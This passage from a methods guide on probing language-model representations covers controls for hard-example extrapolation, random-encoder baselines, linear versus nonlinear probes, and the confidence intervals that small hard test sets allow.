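| The probe can express the rule | Several types of probe | At least one of them passes |

A probe learns from the easy set how common each label is, and it loses accuracy on a hard set with a different mix of labels. This happens with determiners and conjuncts in the arc-length split. Keeping label proportions equal across the two sets prevents this problem.

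The control setup shows whether hard training examples help, but not how many the probe needs. A researcher can find out by adding 10, 30 and then 100 hard examples to the easy training set, weighting them enough to affect training, and testing on other hard examples. A steep rise in the score suggests that the property was already available in the vectors and that the easy examples had led the probe to rely on something else. A slow rise suggests that the probe is learning the task piece by piece.

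Random encoders help separate these cases. If adding 100 examples raises a probe's accuracy from 40% to 80% on the trained model and from 40% to 75% on a random encoder, most of the gain comes from what the probe can learn by itself. The same check applies when a more powerful probe succeeds where a linear one failed.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan tried five types of probe, three linear and two with a hidden layer. At the best layer for each model, a classifier with a hidden layer averaged 0.677 on familiar corpora and linear regression averaged 0.651. On unseen corpora, the averages were 0.431 and 0.429. The hidden layer gave a small advantage on familiar corpora and almost none on unseen ones, so linearity probably doesn't explain the simpler probes' low scores on unseen corpora.

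A score that stays low under all these controls is reasonable evidence that the property is hard to read from the vectors tested. The property may still be readable from another layer or from another word's vector. For example, when a left-to-right model reads *The chef chopped the onion*, only the vector for *onion* can reflect both nouns and the verb.

### How many hard examples are enough

Strict definitions of "hard" tend to produce small test sets, and small sets give imprecise scores. For an accuracy *a* measured on *n* independent examples, an approximate 95% interval is

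*a* ± 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

With 100 hard examples and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% confidence interval is 80% ± 7.8 points, or roughly 72 to 88%. Halving the margin takes about 400 examples in total, and reducing it to 2 points takes more than 1,500. Words from the same sentence, or sentences from the same template, are not fully independent, so the true margin is often wider.

The gap between the control and extrapolation scores has its own margin of error. Suppose the control probe scores 80% and the extrapolating probe 70%. If each were tested on its own set of 100 hard examples, the gap would be 10 points, give or take 12, so there may be no real difference. Testing both on the same 100 examples is more precise, because only the examples on which they disagree affect the gap. If only the control is right on 15 examples and only the extrapolating probe on 5, the margin shrinks to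 8.5 points. The gap is then probably real, but it could be anything from 1.5 to 18.5 points.
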